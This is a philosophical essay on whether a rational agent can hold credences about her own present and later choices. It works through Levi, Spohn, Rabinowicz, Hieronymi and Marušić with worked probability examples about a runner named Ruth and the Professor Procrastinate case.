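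Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes two kinds of model. A basic model contains the agent's acts and the events she doesn't directly control, and it assigns no probability to any act she is still considering. A reflexive model also contains the decision situations that will lead to her acts, so she can use it to predict the later ones. To determine what the agent should do now, Spohn removes her present decision situation from the reflexive model. In the resulting model, only the acts she decides on in that situation lack probabilities. Usually this is just her next act, but it can include a later one if she settles it in advance.

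Spohn also considers how someone should predict her own behaviour. She has far more data about herself than about anyone else. She knows that she will brush her teeth tonight because she always does, and that she will drive on the right tomorrow because everybody does. But he thinks such predictions are incomplete unless they mention that she will find the act sensible when the time comes. If a fear of heights would keep her out of a gorge whatever she thought best, staying out counts in the model as an event she has to reckon with, like rain, and not as one of her acts. He admits that the distinction is less clear in practice.

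Spohn permits less self-prediction than Levi does. An agent in Spohn's reflexive model believes that she is and will remain rational, and in any later decision situation she gives probability 0 to acts that would be irrational there. If Ruth expects to stay in bed after the alarm on 30% of mornings, she must believe that on those mornings staying in bed will be best by her standards at the time, or that she will have no rational control over whether she gets up. She can't expect to stay in bed while thinking that she ought to run and being able to get up. Levi lets her expect this, because he lets her predict her own choices from her record, as she would predict a neighbour's. That seems the better rule for forecasting, since most people who set alarms have had such mornings.

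### What a wider ban would cost

Rabinowicz reports that Schick, by contrast, extended the weak thesis to later acts in 2000, because one can agonise over them beforehand and they are in that sense already options. But agonising over the run doesn't put it in Ruth's power tonight.

Schick also argued, with examples from game theory, that theorists would lose little by accepting the weak thesis. Game theorists often assume that the players have common knowledge of their rationality: every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. A player then knows that she will choose rationally. Once she has worked out which of her acts are irrational, she knows she will not choose them, which contradicts the weak thesis. Schick replaces this with a weaker assumption, that each player believes the *other* players are rational and believe the same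 of everyone but themselves. Rabinowicz agrees that this is enough when everyone moves once and at the same time. Once a player has an opinion about what the others will do, she can work out what is best for her without first asking whether she will do it.

When players move in turn, the assumption is no longer enough. Rabinowicz describes a game with two players, X and Y, and at most three moves. X moves first. If she goes down, the game ends and each player gets 9. If she goes up, Y moves. If he goes down, the game ends and each gets 0. If he goes up, X makes the last move, and each player gets 0 if she goes down or 10 if she goes up.

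The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts with the last move and works back. At the last move X would go up, because 10 is better than 0. Y can foresee this, so he goes up as well. X can foresee both moves, so she goes up at the start and ends with 10 instead of 9. But this reasoning requires X to predict her own last move before she makes her first.

Suppose X is sure of neither move. Let *q* be her credence that Y will go up if she does, and *r* her credence that she will go up at the end if she gets there. Going up at the start is worth *q* × *r* × 10 to her, and going down is worth 9, so she should go up only if *q* × *r* is greater than 0.9. If both credences are 0.95, going up is worth 9.025, barely more than going down. If *q* stays at 0.95 and *r* falls to 0.9, going up is worth only 8.55, so she should go down and take the safe 9.

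Y needs much less confidence. Going down gives him 0 for certain, so any chance that X will go up at the end is a reason for him to go up. If Y is sensible, X can be fairly sure that he will go up, and most of her remaining doubt is about what she herself will do at the end.

The effect of extending the ban on prediction to later choices depends on which thesis one extends. Schick extends the weak thesis, which rules out only certainty. X then can't have *r* = 1, so she loses the simple argument that treats the last move as settled, but she can still have *r* = 0.99 and calculate the expected value of going up. If someone extended the strong thesis instead, she would have no *r* at all. She could say only that going up is worth something between 0 and 10, and she would have no basis for comparing it with 9. Y could still form a credence about X's last move, even though X could not. Rabinowicz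 is right that depriving agents of predictions about their own later choices would have very serious implications for sequential decisions if the strong thesis is extended, but this overstates what follows from Schick's proposal.

Levi permits exactly the kind of prediction X needs. If she goes down, there is no last move, so *r* is a credence about stage 2 on the supposition that she takes a particular option at stage 1.

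### Why the credences have to be conditional

Levi's passage allows one credence about stage 2 for each option at stage 1. It doesn't mention an unconditional credence about stage 2, and the strong thesis rules one out if the later choice depends on the present one.

Suppose that Ruth has bought a louder alarm clock, so that her credence in running if she sets it is now 0.8. Without an alarm it is still 0.2. Write A for setting the alarm and E for running. The probability calculus connects her outright credence in running with her credence in setting the alarm:

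P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E|not-A)

If she has the two conditional credences and a credence in E, she can solve this for P(A):

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]

Suppose she thinks that, overall, she is 65% likely to run tomorrow. Then P(A) = (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Her opinion about tomorrow therefore commits her to being 75% confident that she will set the alarm tonight, which the strong thesis forbids. So she may have the conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but no unconditional probability of running.

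Ruth might seem unable to have even the first two, because textbooks usually define P(E|A) as the credence in both E and A divided by the credence in A. If she has no credence in A, there is nothing to divide by. Rabinowicz answers that an agent's credences may have gaps, as long as the gaps can be filled consistently in a way that makes the conditional credences equal to these ratios. Ruth's two figures pass this test because they are compatible with any credence in setting the alarm strictly between 0 and 1. Spohn's models avoid the ratio by giving the agent a separate set of credences for each thing she might do.

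Ruth doesn't need the missing credence to choose, but without it she can't give her neighbour a single figure if he asks tonight whether to expect her in the park. She can tell him only that she is 80% likely to be there if she sets the alarm and 20% likely if she doesn't. He may be 75% confident that she will set it, and he can combine the figures to get 65%. Even if he tells her his result and she knows he is a good judge, she can't adopt it while she is still deciding whether to set the alarm.

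Ruth may reason from tonight's options to tomorrow's run, but she can't also have exact credences about tonight's options given tomorrow's run. Suppose she thinks that if she runs tomorrow, the chance that she will have set the alarm is 12 in 13. Imagine 100 such evenings on which she sets the alarm 75 times. She would run on 60 of the mornings with an alarm and on 5 of the 25 without one, so 60 of her 65 runs, or 12 in 13, would follow an alarm. If she set it more or less often, the fraction would be different. Her figure of 12 in 13 therefore commits her to a credence of 0.75 in setting the alarm, just as the 65% did. Rabinowicz makes the general point with four conditional credences and two equations, and credits Levi with stressing it.

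According to Rabinowicz, both Spohn and Levi accept that the strong thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's present options, not only to choices. If a run makes Ruth more likely to be tired at noon, then tonight she can't have an outright credence about whether she will be. If her neighbour goes running when he sees her light on at six, she can't have one about his run either. Levi's comparison with other people therefore covers what Ruth can't predict as well as what she can, and her later choices are as predictable for her as anything else that depends on what she does now.

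The limit does not apply when the later choice does not depend on the present one. Suppose Ruth is 90% likely to drink coffee at work tomorrow (E), whether or not she sets the alarm (A). P(E|A) and P(E|not-A) are then both 0.9, so with an outright credence of 0.9 in E, the formula gives 0/0 and does not determine a probability for A. She can be 90% confident that she will drink coffee without having any view on whether she will set the alarm. Rabinowicz adds that people sometimes face no choice at all, and then there is no present option whose probability a prediction could reveal.

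Exact independence is probably rare. If Ruth gets up early, she may be slightly more likely to want coffee, say 91% rather than 89%. An outright credence of 0.905 would then commit her to a credence of 0.75 in setting the alarm. But she can say that she is about 90% likely to drink coffee, which is almost as informative and implies nothing about the alarm, since every credence in setting it gives a figure between 0.89 and 0.91. Under the strong thesis, therefore, she can still usefully forecast most things she will do tomorrow. The exceptions are mainly acts on which tonight's choice has a large effect, which are also the acts she has most reason to think about tonight.

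At the other extreme, the later choice may be so closely tied to the present one that predicting one means predicting the other. Rabinowicz mentions Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's example of the Absentminded Driver. A driver comes to a junction that looks just like another on the same road, and he can't tell whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, he may need to estimate how he will act at the other junction. But he knows he will have the same beliefs and preferences there and will decide the same way, so the estimate applies equally to what he is about to do now. In the formula, P(E|A) is 1 and P(E|not-A) is 0, which makes P(A) equal to P(E). Rabinowicz counts this among the cases where the strong thesis might cause trouble, and Levi's permission doesn't obviously help, because it assumes that the agent knows which of her choices is the present one.

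### Choosing a strategy and choosing step by step

If Ruth can only predict her later choices, she can't make them now, and this bears on a long dispute about strategies. The extensive form of a sequential decision is its tree, and the normal form lists all the agent's strategies, from which she picks one at the start. Levi claims that the crowding-out thesis rules out treating the two forms as equivalent, as theorists often do.

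X's game shows how they can give different results. Suppose again that she is 95% confident that Y will go up and 90% confident that she will go up at the end. In the normal form, the strategy of going up both times is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than the 9 she would get by going down, so she should adopt it. When she chooses step by step, going up at the start is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55, so she should go down. The normal form leaves out her doubt about the last move because it treats that move as part of what she is choosing.

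Levi seems to reason as follows. If "up, then up" were one of X's present options, she would be deciding about the last move now, and under the strong thesis she could not weigh it up by predicting it. In the tree, she does predict it. She can't both choose the move and predict it, so she faces different problems in the list of strategies and in the tree.

Much depends on this for Levi because of an argument by the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond models decisions as trees and looks for a rule that specifies which options are acceptable at every choice point of every tree. He assumes that acts matter only for their consequences. Levi calls the argument elegant. On his reading, it formalises the equivalence of the two forms and concludes that rational agents must have a complete ordering of their options, meaning that for any two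 options, they prefer one or find them equally good. Levi thinks that people with conflicting values or indeterminate credences can rationally lack such an ordering, so he has to reject the equivalence.

An example shows how the equivalence raises a difficulty for incomplete orderings. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two flats, one near the park and one near her work, and can't rank them. She doesn't consider them equally good either, because a slightly lower rent for the park flat would not make her prefer it to the work flat. Today the landlord offers her the park flat at that lower rent. If she declines, she will choose tomorrow between the park flat at full rent and the work flat.

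In the normal form Ruth has three strategies: to accept today, to wait and take the park flat, or to wait and take the work flat. Waiting and then taking the park flat is inadmissible, because accepting today gets her the same flat for less. But if she decides step by step and waits, she will face two flats tomorrow that she can't rank, and either is admissible. She could then end up in the park flat at full rent without breaking any rule. The two forms therefore conflict if we want them to give the same verdict and also hold that tomorrow's choice shouldn't depend on offers that have lapsed. A complete ordering removes the conflict. If the two flats were equally good at full rent, today's lower rent would make the park flat better than the work flat, and she would accept it today.

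Levi can answer that taking the work flat is not among Ruth's options today. She can accept the offer or wait, and the value of waiting depends on how likely she thinks she is to take each flat tomorrow. If she suspects she would take the park flat, she has a reason to accept now. Being allowed to predict her later choices therefore gives her some protection against paying more for the same flat, but not complete protection, since she may not know how she would choose. Someone who shares Hammond's assumption will regard this as a serious fault. The same flats are available at the same rents whether she chooses in one step or two, and if only consequences matter, it is hard to see why the number of steps should make a difference.

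Levi's opponents can also dispute whether examples like Ruth's alarm count against the equivalence. Suppose she is 80% likely to wake up at six if she sets the alarm and 20% likely if she doesn't, and she always runs if she is awake. Her unreliability then belongs at a chance node. "Set the alarm, and run if awake" is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, "leave it off, and run if awake" is worth 2, and the normal form matches the tree. On this view, the two forms differ only when someone has mistakenly put a chance event at a choice node. This describes oversleeping well, but it fits badly if Ruth wakes up, thinks about the run and decides against it. The 80% is then her credence about a decision, and moving it to a chance node treats the decision as something that merely happens to her.

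One can agree with Levi about strategies without accepting the crowding-out thesis. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent first chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If she thinks the predictor expected her to take one box, causal decision theory recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, although she knows beforehand that taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would be better. Schwarz doesn't regard this as a serious fault, because an agent directly controls only her present act. He thinks she should treat her future acts like another agent's, a comparison Levi also makes.

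In a related post, Schwarz states the issue as a principle about plans. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. Anyone who treats the two forms as equivalent needs every choosable plan to be implementable. In the two-stage Newcomb case, the better plan fails because the agent can't make the later bet when she chooses the boxes. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether she has a credence about the boxes while she is choosing them. Levi's account of which acts count as options separates the two forms, and someone who rejected his ban on credences in present options could accept that account unchanged. The thesis therefore matters less to Levi's case against Hammond than he suggests.

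Spohn keeps strategies but limits which ones an agent can choose. In his example, he has lost his glasses, and his best strategy would be to look in the office if he left them there and in the fridge if he left them there, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where he left them. An agent can make a later act depend only on something she will know at the time, and Spohn thinks she will always know her own decision situation. A strategy she can carry out therefore specifies what to do in each decision situation she might be in, which the rule of rational choice already determines. If Ruth predicts that she will run if she wakes up fresh, adopting the strategy of doing so adds nothing to her prediction. Spohn concludes that choosing such a strategy is the same as predicting one's later acts, because the agent leaves the actual decision to the later situation. Ruth then can't choose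 the strategy "Leave the alarm off and run, however I feel" tonight if she expects that she would rather stay in bed when she feels exhausted.

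## What becomes of the prediction when the time to choose arrives

By Monday night Ruth has set her alarm and has nothing left to decide until morning. The alarm always wakes her, and she went running on eight of the last ten mornings, so she is 80% confident that she will run on Tuesday. Levi and Spohn allow her this credence because the run is a later choice and no longer depends on anything she is choosing now. At six the alarm rings, and she sits on the edge of the bed deciding whether to go. Running is now one of her options, so under the strong thesis she should have no credence about whether she will run. But she remembers her record as well as she did on Monday and feels much as she does on other mornings, so it is unclear what has happened to her 80% credence.

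Rabinowicz raises this puzzle for anyone who accepts the strong thesis but allows agents to predict their later choices. Banning those predictions too would avoid the puzzle, since Ruth would have had no credence on Monday that she could later lose.

### Why new evidence can't remove a credence

On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent changes her credences by conditionalization. When she learns some evidence E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition X should equal her old credence in X given E:

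P_new(X) = P(X|E) = P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) > 0

Suppose that on Monday Ruth has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain at six, 0.24 that it will rain and she will run anyway, and 0.56 that it will be dry and she will run. If she wakes to rain, her credence in running should become 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. If it's dry, it should become 0.56 / 0.6, or about 0.93. She had both numbers in each fraction before she learned anything, so conditionalization can change her credence to anything from 0 to 1, but it can't leave her without one. Jeffrey's version of the rule covers evidence that doesn't make her certain of anything. If she hears something like rain and becomes 70% confident that it's raining, her credence in running should be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.93, or about 0.7.

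When Ruth arrived at 80% on Monday, she already expected to be choosing at six, and she took into account what she might be said to learn then, that the time to choose has come.

Hájek objects that the strong thesis requires two such changes. Ruth's credence vanishes when she starts deliberating and another appears when she stops, and neither change happens by conditionalization. He adds that both break the weaker rule that one should revise credences only on the basis of evidence. The second change seems less worrying, because once Ruth has decided to run, she has new evidence in knowing what she decided. The usual formula still can't describe the change, since she had no earlier credence in deciding to run, so P(E) is missing. But someone who treats conditional credences as basic can say that her credence in running, given that she decides to run, was close to 1 all along. No similar repair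 is available for the disappearance at six.

Hájek also sees a conflict with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which an agent's credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Ruth's figures for the weather satisfy it, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.93 is about 0.8. But if she accepts the strong thesis, she expects to have no credence in running while she is deciding, so there is nothing to average. This problem is less serious, since one could limit the principle to times when she will have a credence.

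### Giving the credence up in order to choose

On Rabinowicz's account, Levi would say that Ruth has to "contract" her opinion about the run, which means giving it up without replacing it. Levi can answer Hájek's complaint that she has no evidence for doing so, because he thinks practical standards govern changes of view even in theoretical inquiry. A change is justified, on his view, if it serves the inquirer's goals at least as well as the alternatives. If Ruth could not choose while she had the credence, her need to choose would be reason enough to give it up.

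But it isn't clear that she has to give up her prediction. Levi conceded in 2007 that such credences are possible but useless. If so, they don't stop her from choosing.

Levi's concession suggests a simpler answer, which is that at six Ruth loses only one use for her credence. Suppose that on Monday she also has to decide whether to set the coffee machine for seven, when she would be back from her run. Fresh coffee after a run is worth 2 to her, a pot that goes cold while she sleeps is worth −3, and the coffee won't affect whether she runs. Setting the machine is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so she should set it. If she were less than 60% confident that she would run, she should not set it.

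Now suppose that she forgot, and remembers the machine at six while she is deciding about the run. She can settle both together, with a run worth 10 to her as before:

- run and set the machine: 12
- run and don't set it: 10
- stay in bed and don't set it: 0
- stay in bed and set it: −3

The 80% doesn't appear in this comparison. If she used it to decide about the coffee separately, she would be treating the run as something she has to wait to find out, when she can decide it now. This is an example of Levi's claim that credences in one's options can't determine expected values.

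This reading removes the puzzle, because conditionalization governs which credences Ruth has, and she still has the one she had on Monday. The reading is also weaker than the strong thesis, since she does assign a probability to one of her options. Levi maintains that she *should* not, because he thinks probability judgments are for evaluating options. But he calls the credence useless only "as far as deliberation is concerned". If her neighbour messages at five past six to ask whether she is coming, she can tell him that she goes eight times out of ten, and he can use that to decide whether to wait for her.

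Vavova also lets a deliberator keep her credence, but unlike Levi she thinks it can still help her plan.

### One part of the mind judges and another chooses

Rabinowicz offers defenders of the strong thesis a different way to keep the credence in line with the evidence. Many cognitive scientists think of the mind as modular, made up of partly separate systems with different tasks. Suppose that one module forms credences and another makes choices. The second needs some probabilities from the first, such as how likely Ruth is to be tired at noon if she runs. But it might not receive the estimate of how likely she is to run. Ruth would then have her 80% credence as a predictor but not as a chooser. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn made a similar suggestion in his 1978 book.

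The first module would also have to withhold its unconditional credences in anything that depends on the run, because the choosing module could infer the 80% from them. This arrangement is possible, since Ruth needs only conditional credences to choose. But Rabinowicz asks why a mind would withhold a credence that doesn't harm its choosing.

Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints, wondered whether the modular theory was just "common sense in fashionable terminology". He says that when we deliberate about what to do, we aren't wondering what we will do. But if someone interrupted to ask, we could start wondering, and would find that we already had an opinion. Sobel thinks nobody would say that we had formed it only when asked, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

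This fits the modular reading and counts against the claim that the credence is gone. It isn't decisive, because Ruth remembers her record and could work out the 80% afresh as she answers. Someone asked for the sum of 30 and 50 also answers at once, even if she wasn't already thinking about it. However, ordinary beliefs don't go away when we stop thinking about them, and Hájek makes the same point about credences. Ruth doesn't lose her belief about her address while she ties her shoes, and a defender of the strong thesis would need a reason to treat her opinion about the run differently.

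### From "will I?" to "shall I?"

In *Heart of DARCness*, Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019) begin by arguing that gaps in our credences are not unusual. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, working out what it means. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and there isn't yet another figure to report. An airport display likewise shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Real agents need time to update, so any realistic account of them will include such gaps. Liu and Price conclude that Hájek's objections from conditionalization and Reflection would count against Marple as well.

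The comparison removes some of the oddity, but Marple is reconsidering because she has found something out, and Ruth hasn't. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and turn to Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) to explain what is special about deliberation. Moran starts from the claim that thinking about one's own present beliefs is "transparent", a term he takes from Roy Edgley. If Ruth is asked whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she searches her memory for evidence about herself, but if she is asked whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She answers a question about her mind by answering one about the weather. Moran thinks the same holds for action. When Ruth asks herself at six, "Will I run?", she answers by considering the reasons for running, and so by answering "Shall I run?". She then knows what she will do because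 she has decided, not because she has predicted it from evidence.

A guesthouse example shows how asking about a present choice differs from asking about a future one. Each morning the owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question asks for a decision, and if he says yes, she can charge him for the toast even if he leaves it. The second asks only what he expects. After a week in which all his forecasts have been wrong, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. The second question now seems to add nothing to the first.

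There are several ordinary explanations of why it seems so odd to ask what a man expects to order while he is deciding what to order. He may be unable to think about both questions at once, like an imaginary robot that chooses its direction by unplugging its processor and tossing it like a coin, and so can't estimate anything during the toss. Deciding what to order may make the question of what he expects trivial. Or his expectation may change too fast to be worth reporting. A phone that predicted his orders would solve the first problem, and Liu and Price accept that the man and phone together can be described as an agent to whom the thesis doesn't apply. They think Moran has a deeper explanation, which is that while the man is deciding, "Do I expect to?" just repeats the question he is deciding. The phone doesn't change this because it isn't responsible for what he decides.

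One reason Monday and Tuesday differ is that Ruth normally treats tomorrow's run as something to estimate and today's as something to decide. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey noticed the same contrast in 1929. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* recounts that he wrote that whether one will do what one is now deliberating about is not "an intellectual problem". One can ask of a later act, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating oneself from one's future self.

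However, the line depends on which question Ruth is asking, and she can ask either one on either day. If the guesthouse owner required guests to order toast a day ahead, her question about tomorrow would call for a decision. If Ruth lies in bed on Monday weighing whether to run in the morning, she is considering the reasons for running, just as she will at six, even though she can't run yet. And at six she can stop weighing reasons and wonder how often she gives in when it is cold. Moran distinguishes deliberating from predicting, whenever they happen, while Levi distinguishes acts that Ruth can perform now from acts that she can't. The two distinctions give the same result only if she deliberates solely about her present options.

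Transparency doesn't show that the credence is lost, either. When Ruth looks out of the window to say whether she thinks it is raining, she may well have had a belief about the rain beforehand, and nothing removes it as she walks over to look. Transparency concerns how she answers the question, not what she already believed. Liu and Price allow that a deliberating agent might keep a record of her old credence, as an airport display might store the previous arrival time. They prefer not to call the record a credence, because it no longer has authority over what she does, but they regard this as a choice of words. If so, they and Levi's 2007 paper describe Ruth at six o'clock in nearly the same way: she can recall the figure of 80%, but she has no use for it in deciding whether to run.

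### Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis

*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* finds the same change in Joyce's view. On that view, Ruth has to go by her record when she predicts a later act, but not when she is deciding on a present one. Joyce holds that a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and he calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

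In Joyce's model she still has a credence, and it follows how good her options look to her. If running and staying in bed look equally good at ten past six, she should be equally confident that she will decide on each, so her credence falls from 80% to 50% even though she has learned nothing new about her habits. Joyce admits that this looks like wishful thinking, but defends it by arguing that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. He therefore doesn't have to explain a gap in her credences, but he does have to explain a change that doesn't come from ordinary evidence.

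Price and Liu ask when this freedom from the evidence begins. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, but before the toss we should still consider any evidence that the coin is biased. If beliefs about one's decisions were like this, Ruth would keep her 80% prediction while she deliberated and could ignore her record only in making the decision. They think Joyce's wording is too weak, because an agent who merely "need not" follow the evidence could still choose to follow it, whereas on their view a deliberating agent has stopped asking the question that the evidence bears on.

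This also explains why Ruth can't treat "I'll probably run" as a reason to run. She is supposed to learn what she will do by deliberating, so she can't start from the answer. She could run because she predicted on Monday that she would and wants to be proved right, but then her reason is that she made the prediction, whether or not she still believes it. She could still believe the prediction throughout, and if she can say at any moment how often she has run, it is hard to see in what sense the evidence is no longer available to her.

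### Trusting a forecast while deciding

All these accounts assume that an agent must give up something about the prediction when she starts to choose. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that often she need not. Hieronymi agrees that predicting and deciding are different, because they answer different questions with different reasons. Evidence bears on whether one will do something, and the considerations in favour of doing it bear on whether to do it. She imagines volunteering for an experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in her brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to. She rejects the further idea that the two questions belong to separate "standpoints", so that someone who takes up one has to lose sight of the other.

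Hieronymi's main example is a woman deciding whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will. The woman trusts her friend's judgment, so she believes it too, and may even say, "Yes, I know I will." But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. Hieronymi bases the forecast on testimony because, if the woman had made it herself by thinking about the case for adoption, an opponent could say that she had already decided and that her certainty was the result. In this example, she is certain before she decides. As she gradually comes to see the reasons, she doesn't need to set her friend's forecast aside, and if anything she becomes surer that her friend knows her well.

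The woman's case is a better test than the phone in the guest's pocket, because Price and Liu could say that the phone's predictions aren't the guest's own, but the woman believes her friend's forecast herself. They could call her belief a stored record that she isn't using, but her confidence in the forecast grows as she deliberates, and a stored record wouldn't change in that way.

Levi would presumably deny that she is choosing at all. If she is certain that she will adopt, refusing is no longer a serious possibility for her, and by his weak thesis it isn't an option. Hieronymi anticipates this objection by distinguishing what is certain from what one's decisions can't affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness that nothing she does can alter. The outcome is uncertain, but she can only plan around it. The adoption, by contrast, is certain, but only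 because she will decide on it, so it would be absurd for her to sit back and wait for it to happen. Hieronymi grants that deciding whether to adopt means answering a question that could be answered yes or no, but she denies that this requires taking the rejected future seriously. We can settle whether twice two is four without entertaining the possibility that it isn't.

Hieronymi's position in this dispute seems stronger, since a decision is pointless only if it would change nothing. Ruth's case is easier than the adoption case, because her 80% credence leaves both running and staying in bed as serious possibilities, even by Levi's standard. Levi could object only that her credence is useless.

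Hieronymi's other example is closer to Ruth's. She pays the neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, with warm coffee in front of her, she decides to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the neuroscientists will somehow change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. Most of this story is compatible with Levi's and Spohn's views, because before 7:30 the decision she predicts is still a later choice. Her prediction and her choice overlap only at 7:30, and Hieronymi relies on the claim that it seems neither natural nor necessary for her confidence to lapse at that instant. The adoption example is stronger evidence against the thesis because the woman deliberates for a long time while holding her belief. A defender could say that the real choice takes place only in the last instant, but then the thesis would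 no longer be about deliberation.

Hieronymi claims this harmony only for cases where someone expects to do what she thinks she should do. If Ruth thought she ought to run but her record showed that she stays in bed eight times out of ten, her evidence would suggest that she will stay in bed, even though her reasons favored running.

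## Whether one may plan around one's own predicted failures

If Ruth usually stays in bed when she thinks she ought to run, then on Levi's view she may plan for that tonight, just as she might plan around a neighbour who rarely turns up. Some philosophers object that she shouldn't treat her own run this way, because whether she runs is up to her, and if she only forecasts it, she may be dodging the decision.

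*Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White 2021) begins with an example that seems to support the objection. A friend has come into a lot of money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away. You suggest he repair his house instead. He agrees that this would be better but says you have missed his point, because he was only predicting what he will do. His prediction may well be accurate, but something is wrong with his speculating about a choice he is free to make.

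Another of White's examples supports Levi. You want to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but these calls usually end with you saying something cruel. You could get through the call without hurting her, but you expect you won't, so you send an email. This seems sensible, although you too are relying on a prediction about your own free choices.

### Professor Procrastinate

Much of the discussion is about a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. Schwenkler and Bierson's *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* quotes the passage in which Jackson and Pargetter specify that neither incapacity nor outside interference would stop him from writing it.

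Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 4 because the editor can then ask someone else, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If *p* is his credence that he will write the review if he accepts, accepting is worth 10*p*, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 0.4. If he has finished two of the last ten reviews he took on and goes by that record, accepting is worth 2 and he should decline.

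Actualists say he ought to decline, because they evaluate an option by what the agent would do if he took it. Jackson and Pargetter explain this in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). Possibilists look at the best he could do, and since he can accept and then write, they say he ought to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the dispute is about whether facts about how someone would freely act help determine her obligations.

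The dispute was originally about what Procrastinate ought to do given that he would not in fact write, whatever he believes about it. Jackson's 2014 version instead uses the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports. White is interested in this version because it concerns someone who must decide without being certain how he will act later. It is also the version that needs a credence in a later choice.

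Actualism has the awkward consequence that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage from another post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. His reason to say no is that he wouldn't write the review after saying yes, and he would no longer have that reason if he said yes and then wrote it. They also think the options we should compare depend on the question we are asking. If we ask whether he should accept, we compare accepting with declining. If we ask what he should do over the whole month, the options include "accept and write", which is the best one.

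This resembles the difference between the tree and the list of strategies in Levi's dispute with Hammond. "Accept, then write" is the best strategy, but by Levi's test it isn't one of Procrastinate's options today, because nothing he can decide today guarantees that he will write. A possibilist could grant this and still deny that his future laziness excuses him now. Actualism does seem to reward his laziness, since a more diligent colleague with the same invitation would have to accept and do the work. But if he follows the possibilist's advice and then procrastinates as usual, the book may never get a review.

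### Coherent predictions that may still be improper

Procrastinate's credence of 0.2 is coherent, since it is conditional on his accepting and can fit with everything else he believes. A married man who gave himself a 30% chance of being unfaithful within ten years could be coherent too, though his wife might reasonably object to his estimate. The dispute over whether Procrastinate may rely on his prediction is about whether it is a proper attitude to take toward his own conduct.

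The crowding-out thesis doesn't settle whether one may plan around one's own predicted failures. White agrees with Levi that credences in one's present options can't help one decide. Suppose that at six o'clock Ruth treats "I'll probably stay in bed" as a reason to get up. If she decides to get up for that reason, she should no longer think she will probably stay in bed, so she loses her reason to get up. But when you are deciding whether to phone your mother, the prediction that you would be cruel to her if you phoned isn't a prediction about whether you will phone. White concludes that any case against using such predictions must rest on something other than the crowding-out thesis.

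### Marušić on evading a decision

Berislav Marušić makes such a case in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He says we "epistemically evade" a decision if it is up to us whether to do something, but we settle whether we will do it by looking at evidence about ourselves instead of the reasons for and against doing it. An act is entirely up to us, in his sense, if we could fail only by not trying hard enough or long enough. Writing the review is such an act for Procrastinate. So on Marušić's view, Procrastinate should ask whether the review is worth writing and, if it is, decide to write it and expect that he will.

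Procrastinate's past failures still matter, because Marušić takes them to show how difficult the review will be. In Marušić's own example, someone considering whether to drink less coffee may decide against it because it would take willpower, be unpleasant and interfere with her work, but not because she would probably fail. Whether Procrastinate treats his record as evidence of difficulty or of what he will do can change what he should do. Suppose the effort of making himself write reduces the value of accepting and writing by 3. If he treats his record as evidence of difficulty, accepting and writing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than the 4 he gets from declining, so he should accept. If he treats it as evidence of what he will do, he should decline, because accepting is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2 even before the effort is counted.

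In terms of credences, Marušić's view is that Procrastinate should be confident that he will write, perhaps at 0.95, even though an observer would put the probability at 0.2. Both credences are coherent, so the probability calculus doesn't determine which one Procrastinate should have.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the general problem as how to consider evidence in making a decision without turning the decision into an estimate. Part of Marušić's answer is that evidence about temptation may help someone work out how to do what she has decided to do. A gambler who has decided to stop may keep out of casinos because he would probably give in there. He has already decided whether to gamble by considering the reasons, and he uses the evidence to decide where to go.

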